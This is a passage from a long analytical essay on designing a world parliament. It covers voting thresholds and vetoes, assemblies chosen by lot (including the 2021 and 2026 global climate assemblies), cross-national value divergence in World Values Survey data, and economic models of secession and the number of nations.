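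A required supermajority can also become harder to reach as a chamber grows. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the United States constitution has become harder to amend as the bodies that vote on amendments have grown, although the required fractions have not changed. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, the proposal has about a 48 per cent chance of winning two-thirds of a chamber of nine. That chance falls to about 10 per cent with 99 members and roughly 1 in 100,000 with 999, because the share in favour in a large chamber is almost always close to 60 per cent, which is below two-thirds. If each member had a 70 per cent chance of supporting the proposal, it would be more likely to pass in a larger chamber. Members who follow parties do not vote independently, so the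 real effect is smaller.

The case for a high threshold is strongest when a decision is hard to reverse. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) study a polarised electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave an arrangement it could not rejoin. Supporters of leaving need to win only once, and if they had a 10 per cent chance in each vote, they would have an 88 per cent chance of winning at least one of 20 votes. Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. The same reasoning would apply to giving a world parliament a new power it could keep permanently.

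Group vetoes give stronger protection but make proposals harder to pass. If each group has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal and they decide independently, two groups both accept it 81 per cent of the time, and ten groups all accept it 35 per cent of the time. If all 193 members of the United Nations had a veto, a proposal would pass only 14 per cent of the time, even if each member had a 99 per cent chance of accepting it.

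Vetoes also appear in the theory of voting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard relaxed Arrow's consistency condition to cover only strict preferences and kept the other conditions. He found that every method that meets these conditions gives power to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "liberum veto oligarchy". Its members get their way when they all agree, and each can block what the others want. The name comes from the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, where a single deputy could stop all business, and deputies did so often enough in the eighteenth century to paralyse it.

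Constitutional rights cause less deadlock, because they remove only certain decisions from the majority. A world constitution could forbid the parliament from banning a religion or taking people's land without compensation. Courts would have to decide what the rights meant, and people who disagree about values would disagree about their meaning too. Rights would also do little to help a group that lost every ordinary vote on taxes and spending.

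A proportional executive gives every large group a share in running the government. Northern Ireland requires its largest unionist and nationalist parties to govern together. After decades of violence, the arrangement has helped to keep the peace, but the government stopped functioning for three years from 2017 and for two more from 2022, each time because one of the two parties walked out. Switzerland has shared its seven-member executive among its main parties since 1959 with much less trouble. Swiss voters can hardly vote such a government out, but they can reject its laws in referendums. A world government of this kind would need referendums open to about five billion voters, or some other check on its power.

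## Whether people chosen by lot could represent the world

Filling a world parliament by lot would take only as many people as it has seats, while a worldwide election or referendum would need about five billion people to vote. Choosing decision-makers by lot is called sortition, and ancient Athens used it for its Council of 500 and most of its public offices. Modern governments have mainly used it for citizens' assemblies, in which about 100 people hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion.

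The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore wants to give real power to assemblies chosen by lot. Elections favour people who are unusually confident, well connected or rich. According to Mansbridge's introduction to a symposium on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, Landemore would put ordinary citizens at the centre of politics instead of the "extraordinary" people who win office. In *Think You Can Do Better Than Our Politicians?*, Landemore argues that this would make democracy more equal and also smarter, because a varied group notices problems and solutions that a group of similar people would miss.

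Some of her arguments get stronger as the population grows. A candidate in a constituency of 8.3 million needs a party or a fortune to reach the voters, while people drawn by lot don't have to campaign. Members drawn by lot also have more reason than voters to study a question. A voter in a world election might have a 1 in 630 million chance of deciding the result, but the same method gives a member of a 1,000-seat chamber about a 1 in 125 chance of deciding a vote.

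### Why a small sample can be enough

Like an opinion poll, a chamber of 1,000 people drawn by lot would reflect the views of the whole world about as accurately as those of one city. Suppose a share p of the population supports a carbon tax, and a lottery draws n people. About 95 per cent of the time, the share of supporters among them will be within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If opinion is evenly split and the chamber has 1,000 members, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The formula leaves out population size because it assumes the population is much larger than the sample. In a town of 10,000, where the sample would include a tenth of the residents, the true margin is 2.9 points.

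Each person's chance of serving shrinks as the population grows. Athens had perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens and let nobody sit on the Council more than twice, so a large share of them served at some point. Landemore values lotteries partly because people can take turns at representing and being represented. But if a world chamber replaced all 1,000 members every year, a person's chance of serving at some point in 50 years would be about 1 in 166,000. Giving each person a 50% chance over the same period would take about 114 million new members a year.

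### Who a random body leaves out

A body chosen by lot can easily include nobody from a small group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of humanity, each draw has a 99 per cent chance of picking somebody else, so the chance that a body of 100 includes none of the group's members is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

| Members drawn | Margin of error | Chance of missing a group of 83 million | Chance of missing a group of 8.3 million |
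|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1 in 23,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | Practically zero | 1 in 22,000 |

A small body's majority can also differ from the world's. If 55 per cent of humanity supported the carbon tax, a random body of 101 people would have a majority against it about 16 per cent of the time. With 1,001 members, that would happen less than once in a thousand draws.

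Organisers can use quotas to guarantee seats for particular groups. A quota that matches a group's share of the population, such as half the seats for women, reduces the role of luck without favouring anyone. A quota above the group's share makes people's chances unequal. If a body of 100 reserved one seat for a group of 8.3 million, each person in the group would have a 1 in 8.3 million chance of selection, about ten times the chance of anyone outside it. Each added characteristic also multiplies the number of combinations organisers have to consider. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and three attitudes to climate change make 72 combinations, not counting where people live.

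The arithmetic also assumes that everyone invited accepts, but few people do. Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly held in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. If half of humanity worries about climate change, and those who worry are twice as likely to accept an invitation, two-thirds of the volunteers will be worried about it, however many people the organisers invite. Organisers can correct this with quotas based on attitudes, but only for attitudes they thought to ask about.

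### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which met in 2021, was the first citizens' assembly to draw its members from the whole world. Civil society groups organised it without a commission from any government. It received nearly $1 million from several foundations and the Scottish government, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects.

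*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how the assembly's 100 members were chosen by lottery. An algorithm first picked 100 points on the map, favouring places where more people live. China and India got 18 points each, while Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most affected by climate change, got none. A local organisation near each point then recruited a handful of candidates. From this pool of 675, a second lottery chose one person for each point, so that the members matched the world's population in gender, age, education and views on climate change. Half of the members were women, about a third had never attended school or had left before the age of 12, and 32 per cent did not think climate change was a global crisis.

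The draw was less random than this suggests. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and candidates, but some hosts recruited friends or people they had worked with. Pandemic lockdowns prevented door-to-door recruitment in many places, and a host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. So although the algorithm chose the places fairly, people living near them could be selected only if the host could reach them.

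The members met online for 68 hours between October and December. They spoke at least 13 languages, and because the organisers used English as the common language, 64 per cent of members needed a translator. The quality of translation varied. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed a translator giving opinions that the Hindi speaker beside him had not expressed. Other translators had to condense long personal stories into one sentence. English speakers seemed more confident and tended to dominate the discussion. Every member received $600, but taking part required far more effort from some than from others. One South American woman travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and translator, and rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

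Curato and her colleagues found that the members' backgrounds were more varied than the views they expressed. Although nearly a third of members did not see climate change as a global crisis, nobody denied climate change in the discussions the researchers analysed. Members also said little about adapting to it and did not question whether economic growth could continue. Some may have changed their minds or kept quiet, but the briefing probably also influenced what they said. A committee of nine experts advised on the question, the witnesses and the learning materials, and it gave priority to action possible within five years. Many members saw the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers. The experts' talks were recorded in advance, so members had little opportunity to challenge them.

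Although Curato chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, the evaluation is frank about what went wrong. It recommends trying live speech translation software, which would have helped the Hindi speaker and let members replay what they had missed. But it also warns against relying too much on technology. Many members joined by mobile phone over poor connections, and they found simple slides and WhatsApp messages easier to use than the online whiteboard the organisers had planned. Some members' electricity also kept failing, which better translation software would not have fixed.

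The assembly presented a People's Declaration at COP26, the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had praised the project, but *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the summit nor any individual government formally endorsed the recommendations. The organisers had kept their distance from governments to protect the assembly's independence, so no government had promised to respond. They also released the declaration as a draft on the summit's opening day, when much of the negotiating was already over. The share of members who expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference fell from about 70 per cent at the start to little more than half after the summit.

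### The assembly of 2026

Many of the same organisers tried again with a narrower subject, food and climate change, and more political support. In November 2025, Brazil, which presided over that year's climate summit, launched a "Citizens' Track" to connect local assemblies with a permanent global one. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) described the track as a direct, formal role for ordinary citizens. Brazil's support gave the new assembly the formal tie to the climate summits that the first had lacked, but did not oblige other governments to adopt anything.

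Under the selection rules in the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, everyone in the world was to have a "near-equal" chance of selection, subject to limits on members from any one country or region. The organisers required members from at least 60 countries and gave slightly more places to those most vulnerable to climate change. They gave up some equality of chances to avoid the gaps of 2021. The 105 members met online for 42 hours between January and March 2026.

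The assembly's 105 citizens agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85 per cent support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). One was that at least three-quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practices instead of output. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions. Rich Wilson, who wrote the article, helped organise the 2021 assembly and works for the foundation behind the new one. He takes the shift as proof that ordinary people can handle hard questions if they have time and evidence.

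That may be right, but one-sided briefings or members' wish to agree with each other could also explain a shift of 29 points. The organisers could test for one-sided briefings by running two assemblies on the same question, with different members and separately chosen experts. If both assemblies shifted the same way, the briefings would be a less likely explanation.

A larger assembly would also be more accurate. The organisers of the 2021 assembly hoped to draw 1,000 locations in future, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, while those of the 2026 assembly kept to about 100 people to allow better conversation. But the 2021 members talked mostly in groups of four to six, so an assembly of 1,000 could keep groups of that size by having about 200 of them. Even if the cost rose tenfold to $10 million, it would be tiny for a world government. The harder job would be combining the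 proposals of 200 groups into one text that the members still recognised as theirs.

### Whether anyone should defer to them

These assemblies only gave advice, so people who disagreed could ignore them. If a chamber drawn by lot could impose a carbon tax, coal miners would want to know why they should pay it.

People might complain that they never authorised the members chosen by lot. Landemore answers that people can authorise the lottery itself, for instance by approving it in a referendum, just as they accept an electoral system without having voted for every member. In their surveys on world government, Ghassim and Pauli did not ask whether people would accept a lottery.

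The miners also could not remove anyone chosen by lot. Lafont and Urbinati stress in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power* that elected politicians who ignore the public risk losing their seats. People drawn by lot have no mandate and do not face re-election, so they can decide as they see fit. Courts could still punish bribery, and short terms would limit the harm any member could do, but neither would give the miners control over policy. Voters in a huge electorate can at least remove a government by acting together.

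Lafont and Urbinati's deeper objection is that an assembly chosen by lot requires everyone else to defer to it. Its members study a question for weeks and often change their minds, so we should expect their conclusions to differ from the opinions of a public that hasn't done the same. When they do, people outside have to accept the judgment of a few strangers without having heard the discussion that persuaded the members. Lafont and Urbinati do not think this becomes democratic because everyone has an equal chance of selection, which would be 1 in 83 million for a world assembly of 100.

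Supporters of lotteries can reply that the difference is intended, because the assembly shows what the public would think if everyone had time to study the question. That is a good reason to consider the assembly's advice, but a weaker reason for a miner to obey it, since she has to trust that the sample was fair and the briefing balanced, and in 2021 there were grounds for doubting both. Being like the miners also does not by itself entitle someone to decide for them. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) compares the idea of "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people.

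In *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, Landemore (2017) argues that deliberative democracy, which bases decisions on public discussion, should stop relying on elected parliaments because it could otherwise suffer from the public's loss of faith in elected government. She does not expect people outside the assembly to defer to it blindly. Her open democracy would let them propose laws and force referendums on decisions they dislike. The miners could then challenge the tax without waiting for an election, though on a world scale they might have to collect tens of millions of signatures.

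Organisers also have a lot of power over what an assembly discusses. In 2021, a central group of ten, six of them based in Europe, led the project, although about 85 per cent of the members came from developing countries. A permanent assembly could choose its own topics, though somebody would still have to pick the experts. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a standing citizens' council has chosen the subjects for temporary assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to respond to the assemblies' recommendations.

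A lottery has one clear advantage over a world election in that it can include people from countries without free elections, as it did in 2021, when China had 18 places. An elected parliament would have to leave those countries out or let their governments choose the members. But members who fear their government may not speak or vote freely, and community hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event.

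The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis would add a permanent citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, to the elected European Parliament. Lafont and Urbinati ask which body would win if they disagreed. If the parliament always won, the assembly would only be advisory, and if the assembly won, a few people drawn by lot could overrule the voters' representatives. A constitution could instead require both to approve a law, as the two houses of the US Congress must. Neither could then impose a carbon tax alone, but an assembly of 100 people could still block one that most of the world's voters wanted.

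Lafont and Urbinati would use lotteries to help the wider public set the agenda. Campaign groups that collected a fairly small number of signatures could submit a proposal, and citizens' assemblies across Europe would review and improve it. Public authorities would then have to debate it, or voters would decide in a referendum. Landemore also wants citizens to be able to propose laws and call referendums, so the three disagree mainly about who should make the many decisions that never go to a popular vote. On a world scale, delta farmers could use Lafont and Urbinati's system to get sea defences onto the parliament's agenda without first winning a seat, as long as the parliament had to reply.

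## Whether the world's values are growing further apart

A world chamber would contain people with very different values, whether voters elected them or a lottery picked them. Surveys since 1981 suggest that countries have moved further apart on some moral questions. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected the opposite, writing in 1848 that free trade and the world market were making national differences and hostilities disappear a little more every day. Many social scientists later made similar predictions.

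### What the theories predict

Bonikowski (2010), in *Cross-national interaction and cultural similarity*, traces the modern idea of convergence to modernisation theory, the theory that economic development and cultural change go together. Modernisation theorists expected factories, schools and cities to gradually give poor countries much the same values as rich Western ones.

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart saw wealth as the main cause of changes in values. He argued that as people become richer and more secure, they care less about obedience and more about self-expression and personal choice. As Talhelm (2026) points out in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, Inglehart thought societies would change in the same direction on "parallel trajectories" rather than merge into a single world culture. For example, if acceptance of divorce rises from 20 to 45 per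 cent in one country and from 40 to 65 per cent in another, both have changed as he predicted, but the gap between them is still 20 percentage points.

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington thought the deepest differences were between civilisations with different religions and histories. He expected these differences to revive after the Cold War, partly because travel, trade and media make people more aware of how they differ from others. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt argued that societies can adopt the same modern institutions and run them in their own ways.

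None of these three clearly predicted that differences would grow larger than ever before. The French historian Fernand Braudel came closer, arguing that poverty had once forced all civilisations to live in similar ways. Talhelm develops a similar idea, comparing modernisation to water on a seed. Money and technology let people act on values they already hold, so societies that start with different values may grow further apart.

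### Forty questions in 76 countries

Jackson and Medvedev tested these predictions in 2024 with the World Values Survey, for which a new sample of adults in each country is interviewed every few years. They used answers given between 1981 and 2022 by 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. They chose 40 questions that had appeared in all seven rounds of the survey, such as whether divorce can be justified and whether children should learn obedience.

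They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them by country. For each round, they calculated the standard deviation of those averages, which is roughly how far a typical country lies from the overall average. If three countries score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in one round and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in a later one, the overall average stays the same but the standard deviation doubles.

Variation between countries rose on 27 of the 40 questions, and Talhelm puts the rise across all 40 at 28 per cent. Variation rose by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality can be justified, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on obedience in children. Answers diverged most on questions about what the German political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group.

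Jackson and Medvedev illustrate the trend with two pairs of places. In the table, percentages are the share of people who named a quality as important for children to learn, and decimals are average answers on the scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| Question | Places | Earlier | Later | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience in children | Australia and Pakistan | 39% and 32% | 18% and 49% | 7 to 31 points |
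| Divorce | Australia and Pakistan | 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.74 and 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Homosexuality | Canada and Hong Kong | 0.49 and 0.29 | 0.74 and 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Responsibility in children | Canada and Hong Kong | 53% and 19% | 47% and 52% | 34 to 5 points |

Australians at first valued obedience slightly more than Pakistanis did, and the two countries then moved in opposite directions. They were already far apart on divorce. Canada and Hong Kong each doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020, and both became more accepting of homosexuality, but Canada changed faster. This counts against the idea that equal wealth produces equal values. Talhelm also uses the last row to show that the two places were following different paths, which is an odd choice because their answers became much closer.

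### How much has changed, and where

The largest percentages need some caution, because far fewer countries took part at the start. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses had 11 countries in the first round and 52 in the last, so its figure of a 141 per cent rise is partly a comparison between different groups of countries. They therefore repeated their tests on countries that took part more often. In a fixed group of 33, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Their other models suggest that divergence slowed gradually instead of stopping.

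The average change was also small. Across all the questions, a typical country's distance from the world's middle answer grew by about 0.003 per round, or less than 2 points on a 100-point scale over the whole period.

Much of the change came from rich Western countries moving away from everyone else. On the seven questions that diverged most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more emancipative, while those in Asia and Africa changed little. Asia and Africa have nearly 80 per cent of the world's people, so the majority view in a world electorate has probably shifted less than the Western view. A world parliament would have been more likely to share a Swede's views on divorce in 1981 than it would be now.

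Countries near each other grew more alike. The link between geographical closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength over the seven rounds. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) also found both convergence and divergence in Europe between 1990 and 2014. Former communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards Western Europe's emancipative values, while the Union's eastern neighbours moved away from those values.

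Membership may have drawn these countries' values together, which would encourage supporters of a world parliament. But Akaliyski and Welzel also think people value a shared identity partly because it sets them apart from outsiders. They doubt that a global identity could motivate people as strongly, since it would have no outsiders.

Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, found a more mixed pattern in 18 countries chosen to represent the world's variety. Between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, countries diverged on homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide, even though acceptance of all four grew. They stayed about as far apart on the importance of religion, work, family, friends and leisure. They converged on the qualities parents want in children, which generally shifted from obedience towards independence. Jackson and Medvedev instead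 found divergence on obedience, but they covered more countries and a longer period, which may explain the disagreement. Both studies support divergence on sexual and family morality, but the evidence that values are diverging in general is weaker.

Talhelm adds evidence from China, where provinces that historically grew rice tend to be more collectivist than those that grew wheat. He measured collectivism with census figures on divorce, living alone and three-generation households. The correlation between collectivism and rice farming rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although both kinds of province became richer at similar rates. China has only about 30 provinces, and a stronger correlation does not necessarily mean a wider gap, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

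The comparisons across many countries still end in 2022, so newer worldwide figures could change the picture. The World Values Survey has an eighth round, and *World Values Survey* (2026), from the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, reports results for Greece from 2025. Researchers could also test far more than 40 questions. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models understand cultural change, draws on two international surveys and identifies 408 questions asked at least twice in a consistent form.

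### Differences between people and between countries

Jackson and Medvedev compared national averages and weighted every country equally, so Norway's 5.6 million people counted as much as India's nearly 1.5 billion. That is sensible for studying national cultures, but a parliament elected in proportion to population would face the disagreements among individuals, most of whom live in a few very large countries.

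Statisticians split the total variation in people's answers into two parts. Let B be the variance of the country averages and W the average variance among people in the same country. The share of variation that lies between countries is

B/(B + W)

Country usually explains a small share of the differences between individuals' values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the widest covering 67 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. According to Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, country explained on average only 2 to 12 per cent of the differences between individuals in that work. Fischer and Schwartz thought only conformity values looked like a shared national culture. Jackson and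 Medvedev's question about obedience in children, one of their most divergent, seems to concern conformity.

Other researchers get somewhat higher figures. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of work-related values and found that about 20 per cent of the variation lay between countries. Serrano Montilla and colleagues (2020) asked how far people in 54 countries thought violence against a female partner could be justified, and country explained about 16 per cent of the variation in their answers. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, found that values in 76 countries also vary more within ethnic groups than between them.

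These figures make the growth in national differences look less dramatic. Suppose 10 per cent of the variation on a question lay between countries in 1981, and people within each country went on disagreeing as much as before. A 28 per cent rise in the standard deviation of country averages would increase the share of variation between countries to about 15 per cent, but the standard deviation among the world's people would rise by only 3 per cent. A 141 per cent rise, as on homosexuality, would increase the share between countries to 39 per cent and the standard deviation among people by 22 per cent. It is reasonable to assume constant disagreement within countries, because Jackson and Medvedev found that it rose in some countries and fell in others, with no general trend.

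Even a small share of variation between countries can decide votes. If 60 per cent of people support a law in one country and 40 per cent do in another of equal size, only 4 per cent of the variation lies between the countries, but their majorities want opposite things. If support were 70 and 30 per cent, the share would be 16 per cent, the same as Serrano Montilla and colleagues found for partner violence. Random errors in people's answers also count as disagreement within countries, so the true share between countries is probably somewhat higher than surveys show.

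The same problem affects a more optimistic measure. *A New Way to Look at the Data* measures how far groups' answers overlap, and reports an average of 93 per cent across 22 questions for groups that differ in country, religion, gender, age, education or income. Two countries could overlap that much on a yes-or-no question and still have opposite majorities, with 53.5 per cent in favour in one and 46.5 per cent in the other.

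Whether disagreement within countries helps a world parliament depends partly on how its members are chosen. If each country's delegation follows the national majority, a minority of 40 per cent has no voice in the chamber. Under proportional representation, that minority could elect its own members, who could work with like-minded members from other countries. The large variation within countries is therefore a better argument for an elected parliament than for an assembly of governments.

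### Similar ideals and different applications

People in different countries often rank general ideals in much the same order. Hanel and colleagues cite research in more than 50 countries in which people most valued helping those close to them, caring about all people and nature, and choosing their own path, and least valued tradition and power. This seems inconsistent with the arguments over divorce and homosexuality.

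People can share an ideal but connect it with different behaviour. Hanel and colleagues cite a finding that Turks valued equality as much as other Europeans but supported gender equality less. In their own work, they asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The examples differed between the three countries, but a second group of 677 people could usually tell which value an example from abroad belonged to.

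This suggests that members of a world parliament could at least understand each other's reasons. They might still disagree about laws, which have to deal with specific behaviour. For example, they might vote unanimously for equality and then split over whether daughters should inherit as much as sons. Students also differ less across countries than the general public does, so the public may find foreign examples harder to understand.

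### Which disagreements a world parliament would have to settle

Many political disputes are mostly about interests or facts rather than values. A coal miner and a delta farmer may both care most about their families' security but vote differently on a carbon tax because their interests conflict. Two farmers with the same values and interests may still disagree about the tax because one doubts that it would reduce emissions.

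Parliaments can sometimes settle these disputes without changing anyone's values, by paying to retrain the miner or testing the tax in a few countries first. Neither approach would do much for people who disagree about whether abortion is wrong. A world parliament would still have to deal with the miner and the farmer even if values had converged completely since 1981, and divergence at twice the rate might not have made the tax any harder to pass.

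The seven questions on which countries diverged most are about homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. A parliament limited to climate change, war and pandemics would rarely have to vote on any of them. Pakistan's divorce law does not stop Australia from having a different one, so under subsidiarity each country could keep its own.

Some global decisions would still raise these questions. If the parliament made rules on asylum, it would have to decide whether they protected a man who faced prison at home for homosexuality. If it ran a health fund, members would argue over whether the fund should pay for abortions. A world bill of rights would be the hardest case, because rights to marry, divorce or worship freely would put the most divisive questions into a single law for everyone. A parliament that gradually extended its powers, as Somin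 fears, would face more of these questions.

Global decisions also depend on values that these seven questions do not measure. People disagree about how much the rich owe the poor, and how much we should sacrifice for people not yet born. Trends in attitudes to divorce are a poor guide to whether countries are moving apart or together on these questions. But even if the parliament has no say over family law, people may be less willing to trust members whose moral views shock them.

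### Whether the world has too little variety

Hanson, who warned about a competent world government, thinks the bigger danger is that the world's values are too similar. In *World Value Drift*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls Jackson and Medvedev's results "mildly good news" because most of the world did not follow the rich West, but he thinks the remaining variety is far too low.

He reasons that cultures can drift into harmful values, and that little competition now exists to eliminate them. Suppose each culture has a 30 per cent chance of adopting a value that eventually ruins it. With a single world culture, the chance of worldwide ruin would be 30 per cent. With three cultures that changed independently, it would be 2.7 per cent, and with ten, about 1 in 170,000. Independence matters as much as the number of cultures, because ten cultures that copied each other would be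 little safer than one.

Hanson suspects that this copying is already happening among elites, whom other people tend to follow eventually. His claim about elites has some support. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed answers from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, according to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026). In 70 per cent of the countries, more educated people were significantly closer to Americans in their values than less educated people. Russians with degrees, for example, were much closer than Russians with little schooling. Income and social status did not have the same effect. White stresses that educated people around the world still differ a great deal. The results also do not show that everyone else will follow them.

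The pattern also matters for representation because elected politicians tend to be better educated than their voters. Members of a world parliament might therefore agree with each other more easily than the people they represent would. Their agreement could hide disagreement among the public, and less educated people outside the West would be the most likely to feel that nobody in the parliament shared their values.

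A reader of Hanson's post asked what the present variety was too low for, and Hanson does not say in the post how much would be enough. The survey results also do not show which values would turn out to be harmful, but his argument does not require knowing that in advance, since the point of having many cultures is to find out. A world government that set a single rule for everybody would end these experiments, but it could preserve most of them by leaving family life, religion and education to its members.

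## Whether differences in values make a common government unstable

People can share a government without sharing values, as long as enough of them would rather put up with each other than separate. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant doubted that this could last across the whole world. He argued that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He also thought that differences of language and religion keep peoples apart, and that these differences give them reasons to hate each other and excuses for war but stop any one ruler from absorbing everybody.

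Kant wrote that even a race of devils could establish a stable state if they were intelligent, because a good constitution would set their selfish aims against each other. His objection to a world state therefore concerns distance and concentrated power more than disagreement. In his time, an order from London could take six months to reach India. A modern government can send one around the world in a second, but people may still refuse to obey it.

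He also expected peoples' principles to grow closer as civilisation advanced. But since 1981 countries have moved apart on family and sexual morality, so it matters how much disagreement a common government can survive.

### What it costs to share a government

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) weighs the savings from sharing a government against the drawback of disagreeing with it. A court system or a tax office costs less per person when more people pay for it. But people in a larger territory usually differ more in what they want.

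In their model, the world is a line of length 1 with people spaced evenly along it. A person's place on the line stands for both where she lives and what she wants. Each government costs k, however many people it serves. A government that suits a person perfectly is worth g to her. That value falls by ga for each unit of distance between her and her government's policy, so a higher a means that distance matters more.

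If N governments divide the line equally, each covers a stretch of length 1/N and sets its policy in the middle. Nobody is further from it than 1/(2N), and the average distance is half of that, or 1/(4N). The total cost of N governments is

kN + ga/(4N)

This is lowest near

N = ½√(ga/k)

The number of governments must be a whole number. One government costs k + ga/4 and two cost 2k + ga/8, so one is cheapest while ga is below 8k. When ga is 16k, the formula gives exactly two.

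In this model, a large population does not count against a single government. If more people with the same range of views joined the line, each person's share of k would fall, and the case for one government would be stronger. Only wider disagreement counts against it, and the best number of governments rises only with the square root of ga. If ga grew by 28 per cent, as differences between countries did in Jackson and Medvedev's surveys, that number would rise by about 13 per cent. But nobody has measured ga for the whole world, so we cannot use the model to work out whether the best number is one, ten or 200.

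### Why voters might break up a worthwhile union

Suppose a single world government would cost each person $100 a year (k). With two governments, each person would pay $200, because half as many people would share the cost of each government. If ga is $600, or 6k, one government has the lowest total cost, but many people would still be better off with two. The table adds each person's tax to their loss from living under a policy they do not want.

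| Place on the line | One world government | Two governments |
|---|---|---|
| At either end | $100 + $300 = $400 | $200 + $150 = $350 |
| Halfway between an end and the middle | $100 + $150 = $250 | $200 + $0 = $200 |
| In the middle | $100 + $0 = $100 | $200 + $150 = $350 |
| Average for everyone | $250 | $275 |

In each half of the world, about 58 per cent of people would gain from having their own government. If the halves voted, both would choose to separate, although this would cost humanity about $200 billion more a year. The people who vote to leave do not consider the losses to people in the middle. In general, each half votes to separate once ga passes 4k, but one government remains cheaper until ga reaches 8k.

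This result depends on the model's details. A review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, argues that it follows from their assumption that the loss rises in proportion to distance. A quick calculation supports this. If the loss instead grew with the square of the distance, each half would vote to separate exactly when two governments became cheaper than one.

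A constitution can make secession too hard as well as too easy. If a region could secede only when every person in it would gain, the people on its inner edge, who lose most by leaving, would block secession. A single world government would then survive until ga was nearly 20k, long after two governments had become better overall.

*Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) adds the risk of war. Larger countries can defend themselves more cheaply per person, so voters choose fewer and larger countries when conflict is more likely. If ga is 32k, they choose four countries when there is no risk of conflict, but only two when the chance of conflict, multiplied by what each person has at stake, equals three-quarters of ga.

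A world government would have no foreign enemies to unite its people, but they might still stay in it because they feared war after a breakup. That fear could fade if the government succeeded. After a century of peace, people might assume that separate countries would get along, and see less reason to stay united.

### Paying regions to stay, or leaving them alone

In the example with two halves, people near the middle could pay the others to stay. Paying $50 a year to everyone who wanted to leave would be just enough, and the people near the middle would gain more from the union than they paid.

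In *The Economics of Political Borders*, Spolaore (2012) explains why governments rarely pay regions to stay. They cannot easily measure how much people dislike being governed by others, and people who expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate. The money might also have to go from poor regions to rich ones. And a region may not trust the offer, because the central government can stop paying once the region has given up its chance to leave.

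Italy dealt with the problem of trust by involving another country. In the 1960s, separatists in the German-speaking province of Bolzano turned to terrorism. Under a 1971 treaty with Austria, Italy gave the province more autonomy, including over its taxes, and agreed that disputes could go to the International Court of Justice. A world government could not offer this guarantee because no country would be outside it, so its members would have to rely on its own courts.

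Most governments redistribute money according to income instead, which can make a union less stable. Patrick Bolton and Gérard Roland, whose model Spolaore describes, showed that regions might separate over taxes alone. A rich region can keep more of its revenue by leaving. A poor region may also leave if it wants a very different level of taxation and would lose little by being small. Income gaps would be far larger under a world government than in any country, so the pressure to separate would be stronger.

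Local autonomy removes disputes from the common government, and it costs less than paying people to stay. If local governments took over enough policies to halve ga to $300, one world government would cost people at the ends of the line $250, and two would cost them $275. Nobody would then gain by separating, unless running the local governments cost more than the union saved.

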